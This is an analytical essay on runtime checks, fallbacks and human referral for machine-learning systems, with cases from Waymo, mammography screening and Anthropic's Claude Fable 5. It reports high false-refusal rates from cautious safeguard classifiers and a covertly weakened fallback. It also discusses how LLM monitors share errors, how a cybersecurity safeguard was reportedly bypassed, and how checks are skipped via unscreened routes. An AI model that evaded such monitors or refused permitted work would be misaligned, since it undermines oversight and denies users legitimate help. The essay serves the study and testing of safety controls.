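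Clipping can improve decisions in three situations, however much data the algorithm has. The algorithm may lack information the analyst has, such as a competitor's plan to open next door. The model's form may be unable to express how demand responds to price, or the records may be wrong. If a shop's till logs discounted sales at full price, for example, the algorithm will overestimate customers' tolerance for high prices, and another year of such records will reinforce the mistake.

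An output far outside the range is often a sign of an input error, and clipping can make it look normal. Suppose a program prescribes 10 mg of a drug per kilogram, and a clerk enters a 20 kg child's weight in grams. The program calculates 200,000 mg, which a nurse would question. Clipping it to an adult maximum of 1,000 mg produces a plausible dose that is five times too high. The program should stop processing such a case and record every value it clips.

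When a check rejects a safety-critical number, engineers often replace it with a cautious value rather than the nearest permitted one. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of one car following another in a platoon. A learned model estimates the road friction available to the leading car. If the estimate is too low, the leader can brake harder than the follower expects, and the gap between them is too small. An "uncertainty supervisor" replaces any estimate that is too uncertain with the highest friction the leader could encounter. A "safety margin selector" uses the model's whole range of uncertainty to choose a value just high enough to make the remaining risk acceptable.

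The difference matters because a wide gap wastes road space. The leader's braking distance is v²/(2gμ), where v is its speed, g is 9.81 m/s² and μ is the friction coefficient. At 25 m/s, the distance is 106 m for μ = 0.3, 64 m for μ = 0.5 and 32 m for μ = 1.0. Replacing an uncertain estimate of 0.3 with a worst case of 1.0 therefore widens the required gap by 74 m, while adding a margin that raises the estimate to 0.5 widens it by only 42 m.

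Both designs can also tolerate more uncertainty when a collision would be mild, for example at very low speed. Groß and colleagues found that this improved performance. They also repeat a warning in ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, against dividing driving into categories so fine that each appears to need less protection.

### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

A machine that is already moving needs a fallback that can take control at once. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the Simplex architecture for this purpose. It pairs a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that performs modestly but that engineers understand thoroughly. A decision module lets the complex controller act only while the simple one could still recover. Sha's article *Using Simplicity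 to Control Complexity* (2001) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which had a new, sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

The decision module does not have to judge whether the complex controller's commands are good ones. It has to know only which situations the simple controller can rescue. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary lorry, and the simple controller does nothing except brake at 6 m/s². It can avoid the lorry if:

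**distance > speed² / (2 × 6)**

At 20 m/s the car needs 33.3 m to stop. Switching at exactly that distance would be too late, though, because the module checks only every tenth of a second and the complex controller might accelerate in between. Accelerating at 3 m/s², the car would cover 2 m in that time and reach 20.3 m/s, and it would then need 34.3 m to stop. The module therefore has to switch once the distance falls below about 36.4 m.

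This guarantee assumes that the brakes deliver 6 m/s², which they will not on ice, and that the measured distance is correct. If both controllers and the decision module rely on the same learned perception model, and it fails to detect the lorry, all three will treat the road as clear. The decision module needs an independent measurement, for example from radar.

Simplex also works only for tasks that a simple program can do safely. Engineers can write and verify such a program for braking, but nobody has an equivalent for reading mammograms. A bank's chatbot can fall back on a set of answers that staff have approved in advance. This is easier than braking because the program can check an answer before the customer receives it and has no moving vehicle to bring back under control.

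### Referring cases to people

A confidence threshold refers the cases that the predictor finds hard, whether or not people find them any easier. Learning to defer, which David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), takes the person's accuracy into account. Let r(x) equal 1 if the system refers case x and 0 if it uses the prediction, let h be the person's decision, and let c be the cost of the person's time. Training then tries to minimise:

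**E[(1 − r(x)) · ℓ(f(x), y) + r(x) · (ℓ(h, y) + c)]**

If every error costs 1, the best rule is:

**refer if P(person wrong | x) + c < P(predictor wrong | x)**

Suppose c is 0.01. On blurred scans, the predictor is wrong 10% of the time and radiologists 12%, so referral would increase errors and the clinic should take another scan. On scans of an unusual but clear abnormality, the predictor is wrong 4% of the time and radiologists 1%, so referral is worthwhile. A confidence threshold set at a 5% chance of error would refer the blurred scans and leave the unusual ones to the predictor.

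Training such a system requires records of people's decisions on the same cases, along with the correct answers. These records go out of date as staff join, leave or improve. The formula also assumes that the deployer can always buy another review at price c.

Some of the best evidence on referral comes from breast screening. In 2022 Christian Leibig and colleagues tested software that classified the mammograms it was confident about and referred the rest to radiologists. The software alone was less accurate than the average radiologist. But when it classified 63% of the scans in an external test set, the combination found more cancers than radiologists alone (sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points higher) and correctly cleared more healthy women (specificity was 1 point higher).

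A year later, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues published CoDoC, which learns from past cases whether the software or the clinicians are more reliable at each level of the software's confidence. On British screening records, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual double reading and cut clinicians' workload by 66%, without missing more cancers.

Both studies simulated referral on stored scans. The radiologists had read those scans as part of an ordinary mix, and might perform differently on a day of only difficult ones.

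In 2025, Nora Eisemann and colleagues reported results from actual use in Germany, covering 463,094 women. The software marked scans it rated as normal and alerted radiologists when they had dismissed a scan it rated as highly suspicious. Screening with the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. But radiologists still read every scan and chose when to use the software, so the study was not a randomised trial and did not test letting software decide alone.

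Evidence from government is much less encouraging. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, so an agency can avoid the restriction by having an official approve whatever the algorithm recommends. The others call for human discretion or "meaningful" oversight, but none defines what makes oversight meaningful.

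Green finds that people given these duties often perform them badly. Police officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges, by contrast, often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, which inflated detention rates. They were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of an algorithm's output sometimes increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, and training did not eliminate their tendency to defer to the algorithm. In one of the few favourable results, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

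Most of this research concerns people who see an algorithm's recommendation and then decide whether to follow it. When referring a case to a loan officer, a lender could instead hide the predictor's score until the officer has recorded a decision, so that the officer can't defer to it. This also withholds useful information whenever the score is right, so it suits cases where the check gives good reason to distrust the predictor.

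Referral is also less worthwhile if officers make more errors on hard cases. The lender's limit on the predictor's chance of error was 7% when officers were wrong 2% of the time. If they are wrong on about 10% of referred cases, the limit rises to 15%.

Green's other objection is that human oversight can make a bad algorithm look acceptable. It also shifts blame from the officials who chose the algorithm to the front-line staff who are supposed to catch its mistakes. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that their oversight works, and to win public approval, before they use the algorithm. A private deployer could adopt the evidence requirement without any change in the law.

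### When referrals exceed capacity

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a day and refers 2% of them, or 200, to reviewers who can handle 250. If cases are independent, the daily number of referrals has a standard deviation of about 14, so chance alone will almost never push it above 250.

A change that affects many cases at once is far more dangerous. If a new type of application form or a software fault raises the referral rate to 8%, the reviewers receive 800 cases a day:

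**daily growth in backlog = 10,000 × 0.08 − 250 = 550**

After five days, 2,750 cases are waiting, and a newly referred case waits 11 days for a decision. When the referral rate returns to 2%, the reviewers can handle only 50 extra cases a day, so they need 55 days to clear the backlog. The reviewers can keep up with a referral rate of at most 2.5%.

If reviewers worked faster to keep up, each case would get less than a third of the usual time. Loosening the check's threshold would also shorten the queue, but it would let more cases through just when something unusual is happening to them. It is usually safer to decide in advance what happens when the queue reaches a certain length. A lender can stop accepting applications online and a hospital can send urgent scans to the front, but there is less time to decide with cars on the road.

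### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that a car may also request confirmation that it is making the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at once that a backlog delayed some replies, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

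Fortune reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections and others had to swerve around them. One resident found five Waymos crowding the junction outside an apartment. The company suspended the service that evening, told cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in groups. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars could usually handle a dark signal and that the requests for confirmation had become the larger problem. Waymo had adopted these requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. The company has not published how many requests the cars made or how long the delays lasted, so outsiders cannot tell whether a few more staff would have been enough.

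Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble. In an earthquake, thousands of stationary robotaxis could block the roads that emergency crews need.

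Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. The order of replies mattered because some of the cars were blocking one another, and answering a blocked car was no use until the car at the front of the jam had moved. A system that treats each car as a separate case cannot take this into account. If the power cut had also disabled the mobile network, remote staff could not have helped.

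Smith also disputes that stopping in traffic should count as a safe state. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable condition a vehicle reaches when it cannot continue. Smith has argued for four years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what qualifies. A car at level 4 of that standard has to reach the condition without a person's help, while one at level 3 relies on a person to take over. Smith says level 3 is arguably the right classification for a car that simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not.

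Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of requests. It is giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively", and it has promised better emergency plans. The outage information should shorten the queue in the next power cut, but cars will also make some crossings without a second opinion. The emergency plans therefore still need to specify when the fleet stops taking passengers.

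### Claude Fable 5 and the hidden fallback

Everyone on the road could see Waymo's fallback, but a text system can hide its fallback completely, as Anthropic did for one subject when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a system in which users are notified when a weaker model answers instead. Fable 5 was the most capable model the company had offered to the public. When a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt at distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers), the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered. Using a weaker model makes sense here because Anthropic mainly worried about help that only a model as capable as Fable could give. The company also considered an answer from Opus much better for the user than a refusal.

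According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's apps switch to Opus automatically when a check fires. Software that calls the model directly gets a refusal with a reason by default, but its developer can choose to have Opus answer instead.

Fable 5 still answered requests about frontier model development, such as building the systems that train large language models, but Anthropic made the answers less useful without telling the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original description of the methods, which included altering the prompt and adding "steering vectors", numbers that shift the model's internal activations. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a further estimate that most of the affected traffic came from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

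Anthropic imposed the restriction because it feared that Fable would speed up the work of other developers whose models posed similar risks but might lack comparable safeguards. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) gives the company's explanation for hiding it. People can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one could be narrower, which allowed a quick release with "very few false positives".

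Critics objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collects responses from AI researchers and policy experts. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering others. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, asked in Interconnects why Anthropic had not used a classifier to send these requests to a weaker model, as it did for other subjects. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict this work but treats concealing the restriction as the serious mistake.

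Anthropic's argument about probing has some force, because a visible block shows an attacker that the last attempt failed. That is also why the company doesn't use self-assessment to block answers. But hiding the fallback turns a false refusal into a bad answer. When the cybersecurity check stops a programmer by mistake, they can rephrase the request or use another tool. A programmer whom the hidden check flagged by mistake would receive weakened code, and might spend days looking for the fault or blame the method being tested. People outside Anthropic couldn't check how rare such mistakes were. Their measurements would have shown complete coverage, because every request still got an answer from Fable.

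Anthropic reversed the policy almost immediately. On 10 June it told Goldman that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests about frontier development would now go openly to Opus 4.8, and programs would receive a reason for any refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction itself and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

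### What the visible fallbacks cost

False refusals were already common because Anthropic had set the visible checks cautiously to release the model sooner. Anthropic reported that the checks fired in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that average includes many users who never mention biology or security. In *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, independent testers report much higher rates on technical work, roughly 8% of tasks in one broad index and about 35% in a set of long professional tasks.

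In the same tests, Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when the weaker Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable refused, and 56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. Opus therefore answered more than a third of the questions correctly. Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had produced an answer. A notice of the switch helps only if it reaches the person or program that relies on the output.

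Over the following months, Anthropic tightened one check and loosened another. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on the model after Amazon researchers reported a way around its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. When access returned on 1 July, a new classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. By the company's own account, then, the new classifier added little protection against that technique, despite the extra false refusals.

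Some users concluded that the restored model had become less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside tester showed in a day that the model was the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

The biology check, by contrast, became narrower. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because building a narrower check would have delayed the release by weeks or months. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. If the mix of questions was similar, most of the original fallbacks were triggered by requests that the company now considers acceptable. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still goes to a weaker model, which is now the newer Claude Opus 5.

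Users also gained some control over the fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that they can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the request. The checks cover files and search results as well as the user's messages, so a document somebody else wrote can trigger a switch.

The company now discourages probing differently, by charging for requests that its biology, distillation and frontier-development checks stop before any answer appears. It says these checks have its lowest false-positive rates, but it still charges honest users whose requests they stop by mistake.

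Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with more safeguards. Anthropic published both models' scores, so part of the performance lost to safeguards can be measured. paddo reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench. The cybersecurity checks caused that loss on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack worked on the fallback model. Sending a suspicious request to a weaker model limits what an attacker can gain, but the deployer has to protect that model too.

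Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November and kept strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations that do beneficial work in either field to apply for Mythos 5.2 through its expanded verification programmes. The fallback can therefore depend on who is asking. The full model may answer an approved laboratory's question, while the same question from a member of the public would go to a weaker model.

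## Testing the control layer before relying on it

Suppose a predictor makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases, and a check caught 90% of errors when its developers tested it. The deployer expects 50 errors to get through. But 200 of the 500 come from one scanner type, and on those images the check catches only 30%:

**errors let through = 300 × 0.10 + 200 × 0.70 = 170**

The check's real catch rate is 66%. The 90% need not have been a mistake, because the developers may have tested on few images from that scanner. The deployer needs a different figure, which is how often the check fails on the cases that this particular predictor gets wrong:

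**P(wrong and let through) = P(wrong) × P(let through | wrong)**

To measure the last term, a test must run the predictor and the check on the same labelled cases. Retraining the predictor changes this term even if the check stays the same, because the new predictor makes different errors.

### Why errors and misses coincide

If neither the predictor nor the check was trained on many images from the second scanner, both will probably be unreliable on it. Sharing features or a base model has a similar effect. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests three checks on a network that finds the runway in simulated landing images. With heavy noise added, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and a check that examines numbers from its last internal layer caught only about 6% of those errors. A check on simple image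 properties, such as brightness, caught all of them, but it did so by rejecting every image.

A check that relies on the predictor's confidence can miss almost all of the predictor's errors. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues trained a random forest to detect attacks in network traffic, leaving three kinds of attack out of the training data. The forest was wrong on 12.3% of the test cases. Rejecting every prediction with confidence below 80% caught 0.3% of the errors, because the forest was nearly always more confident than that. A separate model that screened the inputs caught 79% of the errors, but it rejected 22% of all cases, more than half of which the forest had classified correctly.

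Engineers often hope to avoid shared failures by having one language model check another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which two models accept the same false claim:

**joint error = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the joint error rate is 0.5% if the errors are uncorrelated, about 2.5% if ρ is 0.3, and 5% at worst.

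In tests on 15 open models, choosing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced the joint error only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the models' internal activations, the joint error rose slightly. The models' individual accuracy mattered more than whether they came from different families. The models were judging fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may overlap more when one model judges another's answers.

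Adding more models has limited value too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. *SynthAVE* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent judges a panel is worth:

**effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2.

Much of this overlap in errors arises because some cases are harder to judge than others. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) had three copies of a language model judge the same teammate. Depending on the model, all three were wrong together 3.5 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, and most of the excess came from some teammates being harder to judge. Using different models does not remove that part of the excess. The rest may grow as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large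 Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

### Evidence that two checks fail independently

To test whether the two checks are independent, the deployer runs both on cases that the predictor gets wrong and counts the errors that both miss. If each check misses 20 of 100 errors and the checks are independent, they should both miss about four. Eighteen joint misses would mean that the second check adds almost nothing. Four would be encouraging but weak evidence, because the upper bound on the joint miss rate would still be about 9%. With 40 joint misses in 1,000 errors, the bound would be about 5.2%.

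The deployer should repeat the count of jointly missed errors within each important group. Suppose 200 of the 500 errors come from the difficult scanner, and two checks each miss 70% of those errors and 10% of the rest. Even if their misses are unrelated within each scanner type, both checks miss 98 + 3 = 101 errors. Multiplying their overall miss rates of 34% would predict only 58. Replacing one check with another that is weak on the same scanner would not help. The deployer needs a check that works on that scanner, or has to exclude the scanner.

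Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that needs no labels. Testers ask both models about a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones, so it gives only a minimum count of shared errors.

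### A test plan

| Cases | How to obtain them | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Label a random sample of recent cases | Error rate within the target |
| Edge of scope | Take cases just inside and outside each written limit | Only those inside pass |
| Beyond scope | Alter or collect cases at several distances | The check fires before errors become common |
| Fields removed | Delete entries from complete records | The check fires when the gap could change the decision |
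| Harmless but similar to forbidden | Ask people who know the subject to write them | Few false refusals |
| Important subgroups | Collect enough labelled cases from each | Acceptable results in every group |

When the data contain several records from the same patient or machine, all of them must go on the same side of the split between building and testing. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested this by predicting the remaining life of jet engines, with intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. When they set the width of the intervals using engines the model had not seen, one standard method's intervals contained the true value 96% of the time. When they used other readings from engines in the training data, the figure was 90% on new engines, and 78% in the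 worst group.

A test of the age limit in the scanner example should include a patient one day short of 22 and another on their 22nd birthday. It should also include every spelling of the scanner's name found in the files.

Cases beyond the scope need several steps because a check can work at both ends and fail in the middle. Dario and colleagues blurred the runway images as if through frosted glass, at three strengths, and measured how many of the network's errors the image check caught:

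| Blur | Network wrong | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 27% | 19% |
| Medium | 39% | 16% |
| Strong | 41% | 70% |

Medium blur did nearly as much damage as strong blur, but the check hardly reacted to it. A test with only the strongest blur would have missed this.

Removing fields from complete records is useful because testers already know the right answer. They should remove fields in the combinations that go missing in practice, such as a whole panel of blood tests, and include one entirely blank record.

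Harmless questions that resemble forbidden ones are rare in ordinary traffic, so a random sample contains too few of them. Testers therefore need a separate set of such questions, for example one about how to treat a pregnant applicant's maternity pay. They should report false refusals on this set separately, because a rate measured on deliberately difficult questions is a poor estimate of how often the average user is wrongly refused.

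### What to report

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines three measures that Dario and colleagues use in a simplified form. Safety gain is the share of all cases that are wrong and stopped, residual hazard the share that are wrong and let through, and availability cost the share that are right but stopped. They convert directly into the two standard measures:

**coverage = 1 − safety gain − availability cost**

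**selective risk = residual hazard / coverage**

Applying these formulas to the ordinary runway images changes how the results look. The position check tests whether the aircraft is within the permitted approach, and the feature check examines the network's last layer.

| Checks in use | Wrong and let through | Right but stopped | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 100% | 20.2% |
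| Position | 15.6% | 15.9% | 79.5% | 19.6% |
| Image | 16.1% | 15.0% | 80.9% | 19.9% |
| Features | 16.2% | 6.6% | 89.4% | 18.1% |
| Position and features | 12.7% | 20.3% | 72.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 17.7% |

Together the checks almost halve the errors let through, and the paper calls them complementary because their combined gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains. But they also stop 41% of the images. Stopping 41% at random would have reduced the errors let through to 12.0%, so most of the improvement comes from answering less often. Removing the image check leaves selective risk practically unchanged and raises coverage from 59% to 72%.

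Despite that comparison, the image check is still useful, because it was the one that caught the noisy images. A report therefore needs to give results with and without each check, on both ordinary and altered cases. Dario and colleagues conclude that checks like these still reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

The report should also give false refusals by group, upper bounds on the error rates, and the delay that the checks add. The average delay can be low even when some cases are very slow, so testers should include the delay for the slowest 1% of cases at the busiest time of day. They should record the versions of the predictor, checks and thresholds, because the results apply only to that combination.

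### A benchmark with graded shifts

The most systematic recent test of this kind is the October 2026 benchmark by Lawal and colleagues. It covers 12 methods that return a range instead of a single number. Each range is meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. A deployer can use the range as a check by abstaining when it is too wide, but if the range is too narrow, the check passes predictions it should stop. The share of true values inside the range, which the paper calls "coverage", is called the hit rate here because this report uses coverage for the share of cases let through.

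The seven public data sets concern the strength of concrete, the heating needs of buildings, the output of a power plant, the resistance of yacht hulls, wear in a ship's turbine, the remaining life of jet engines, and carbon monoxide readings from a street sensor in Italy. The researchers tested each method at three levels:

- With no shift, they split the data at random.
- With a mild shift, the training and test cases overlap but in different proportions. In most data sets, a case with an average value of the chosen variable had a 50% chance of going into training, and one a standard deviation higher had an 18% chance.
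- With a severe shift, five data sets required extrapolation, for example from concrete up to 28 days old to older concrete. The other two changed the conditions. The engines developed a new kind of fault, and the street sensor went into its first winter.

The researchers tuned every method on training data only and repeated each test five times. The table gives average hit rates over the seven data sets.

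| Method | Source of the range | No shift | Mild shift | Mild shift, worst group | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Distance from the training data | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% |
| Bayesian neural network | Networks with randomly drawn weights | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One network with random parts switched off | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% |
| Deep ensemble | Five separately trained networks | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% |
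| NGBoost | Trees that predict a mean and a spread | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% |
| Quantile random forest | Spread of similar training cases | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% |
| LightGBM quantile | Trees that predict each limit | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% |
| Quantile network | A network that predicts each limit | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% |
| Split conformal | Past errors, same width everywhere | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% |
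| Conformalised quantile regression | Predicted limits, widened using past errors | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | Gaussian process, rescaled using past errors | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% |
| Weighted conformal | Past errors, weighted by similarity | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% of answered cases |

With no shift, the four conformal methods performed as guaranteed, with hit rates of at least 94.6% on every data set. Under the mild shift, only weighted conformal prediction still averaged 95%, although the conformal Gaussian process came close. Under the severe shift, none of the 11 methods that always return an answer averaged close to 95%. Lawal and colleagues found no consistent ranking among these methods, but seven data sets are too few to rule one out.

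The methods failed in different ways. Tree-based models predict a constant beyond the last value they learned. For buildings with 40% glazing, two of them predicted a heating load of 22.8 kWh per square metre, the value they had learned at 25% glazing, but the actual average was 25.4. The tree-based methods had hit rates of 2% to 4% on these buildings. The Gaussian process widens its range away from the training data, sometimes so much that the range is useless. With default settings, its ranges for the ship's turbine included every true value, but they were twice as wide as the whole spread of the data. The deep ensemble's ranges tended to be wider where its errors were larger, but they were not wide enough.

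Weighted conformal prediction is the only one of the 12 methods that can abstain. It abstained on 85% of the severely shifted cases on average, and on 98% in the five data sets that required extrapolation. Abstaining is reasonable when the training data contain no information about the new region. But the method still answered 3% of the older-concrete cases, about eight per run, and its hit rate on those answers was 67%.

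Under the mild shift, it abstained on more than half of the heating cases and three-quarters of the yacht cases because those small data sets had too few relevant past errors to work from. Giving it the exact similarity weights instead of estimates made it abstain slightly more often, so a better estimate of similarity would not have fixed this.

### Forecasts and mass spectra

A check that works in one field can do harm in another. Inácio and colleagues transferred several checks to monthly tourism forecasts. With no check, the average error, scaled to the size of the values, was 0.288. Rejecting the 40% of forecasts with the widest prediction intervals raised it to 0.325, because wide intervals tended to go with smaller errors. Their learned check, after further training on earlier tourism data, lowered the error to 0.215. A simple check based on how much recent errors varied gave 0.228,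 and perfect knowledge of the errors would have given 0.172. On quarterly tourism data, the interval check lowered the error slightly, from 0.272 to 0.259.

Resemblance checks did almost as badly in the study of mass spectra by Jürgens and colleagues. The 17,556 test spectra all came from molecules structurally different from those in training. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is random rejection, two distances from the training data scored about 0.98 at predicting whether the top-ranked molecule was correct, while uncertainty about the ranking scored 0.35. When the right molecule had to be among the top 20 at least half the time, the system could keep up to 87% of the spectra. When the top-ranked molecule had to be right that often, the system could keep only a small fraction, because that molecule was correct just 13% of the time.

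### Fault tests

All these results assume that the checks run. A fault test finds out what happens when one does not.

Testers first switch off each check in turn. The system should raise an alarm and then fail open or fail closed, as its specification requires. Testers should also send the cases that the disabled check normally stops. If the results are the same with the check on and off, either another check covers the same cases or this one was never connected properly.

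The next test is to slow each check down. Suppose the system waits 200 milliseconds for a check, and at busy times 3% of calls take longer. If the system fails open, letting those cases through unchecked, a check that normally catches 450 of 500 errors will miss about 14 more. If it fails closed, it sends roughly 300 more of 10,000 cases to the fallback. Reviewers who can handle 250 cases a day and already receive 200 would quickly fall behind, so the test has to include the real fallback.

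Khokhar and colleagues describe a watchdog timer, which flags an unusually long or short running time as a sign of a fault. It adds almost no overhead, but it can detect only a few kinds of problem. Normal running times also depend on the hardware, so engineers have to reset the timer's limits after changing servers.

Testers send malformed input, such as impossible ages, dates in the wrong format, weights in the wrong unit, empty files, and documents longer than a classifier can process. They also make the check return an error, to see whether the program treats anything other than an explicit "stop" as approval.

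Unreadable numbers deserve their own test. Many programs represent them with a special value called NaN, for "not a number", and an ordinary greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN counts as false. Two rules that look equivalent then have opposite effects:

**stop the case if distance > limit**

**pass the case only if distance ≤ limit**

If the distance is NaN, the first rule lets the case through and the second stops it.

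### Shifts nobody simulated

A test covers only the changes its designers thought to include. If Dario and colleagues had altered their images only with noise, the image check would have caught every error at all three strengths, and they would have missed its weakness with frosted blur. Even with blur added to the test, the check may still miss errors caused by untested kinds of damage. Khokhar's test with missing attacks has a similar limit, because the attacks were new to the classifier but already in a published data set.

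More testing on existing data does not solve this. In the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, settings that improved results on held-out training data also tended to improve them when there was no shift or a mild one. Under the severe shift, the correlation between the two improvements was 0.04, and the tuned version beat the default in 49% of comparisons.

A resemblance check compares only inputs, so it can't reliably detect a change that leaves them looking normal. On any single measurement, at most 1.6% of the street sensor's winter readings fell outside the range seen before December, but the cold and the sensor's age had altered how those readings related to the actual amount of carbon monoxide. In a detailed run, the Gaussian process's hit rate was at least 93% on held-out readings from before December, then stayed between 69% and 74% from December to March.

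Knowledge from outside the data can help, such as a physical law that limits the answer or a few labelled measurements from the new conditions. Without either, the deployer can still abstain. After release, the deployer can check prediction errors on the first labelled cases as a simple warning. Across 77 combinations of method and data set in the benchmark, larger increases in prediction error generally came with larger falls in the hit rate.

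## How checks are bypassed or fail without notice

A control layer that passes every test can stop protecting people after release without producing an error message. The failure can even make the main figures look better. If a programmer accidentally disconnects a lender's resemblance check, more applicants get an instant decision, the loan officers' queue shrinks and coverage rises. The extra errors appear only when borrowers start to default, perhaps a year later.

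### Traffic that never reaches the check

Requests usually reach a predictor by several routes, such as a website, a phone app and other companies' software. A check on one route does not screen requests that arrive by the others.

According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive in a test of election answers because part of the test used its developer interface. The American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the test, which put voters' questions to seven AI products before the November 2026 midterms. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. One in three of Claude's answers and one in ten of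 ChatGPT's were wrong or outdated. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website.

The explanation is plausible in principle. In an older list of its election measures, Anthropic mentioned changing Claude's prompt on its website, but auditing customers' use of Claude through the developer interface. A changed prompt can correct an answer before a voter reads it, while an audit can only find misuse afterwards.

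But if inactive safeguards had caused most of the errors, the website should have done clearly better. The safeguards may not catch outdated facts even when they are active. Before the election, Anthropic found that two of its models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time when asked about the midterms. If similar rates held in the October test, missing searches could explain at most about 8 of the 33 percentage points. The other wrong answers would have come after a search that ran as intended.

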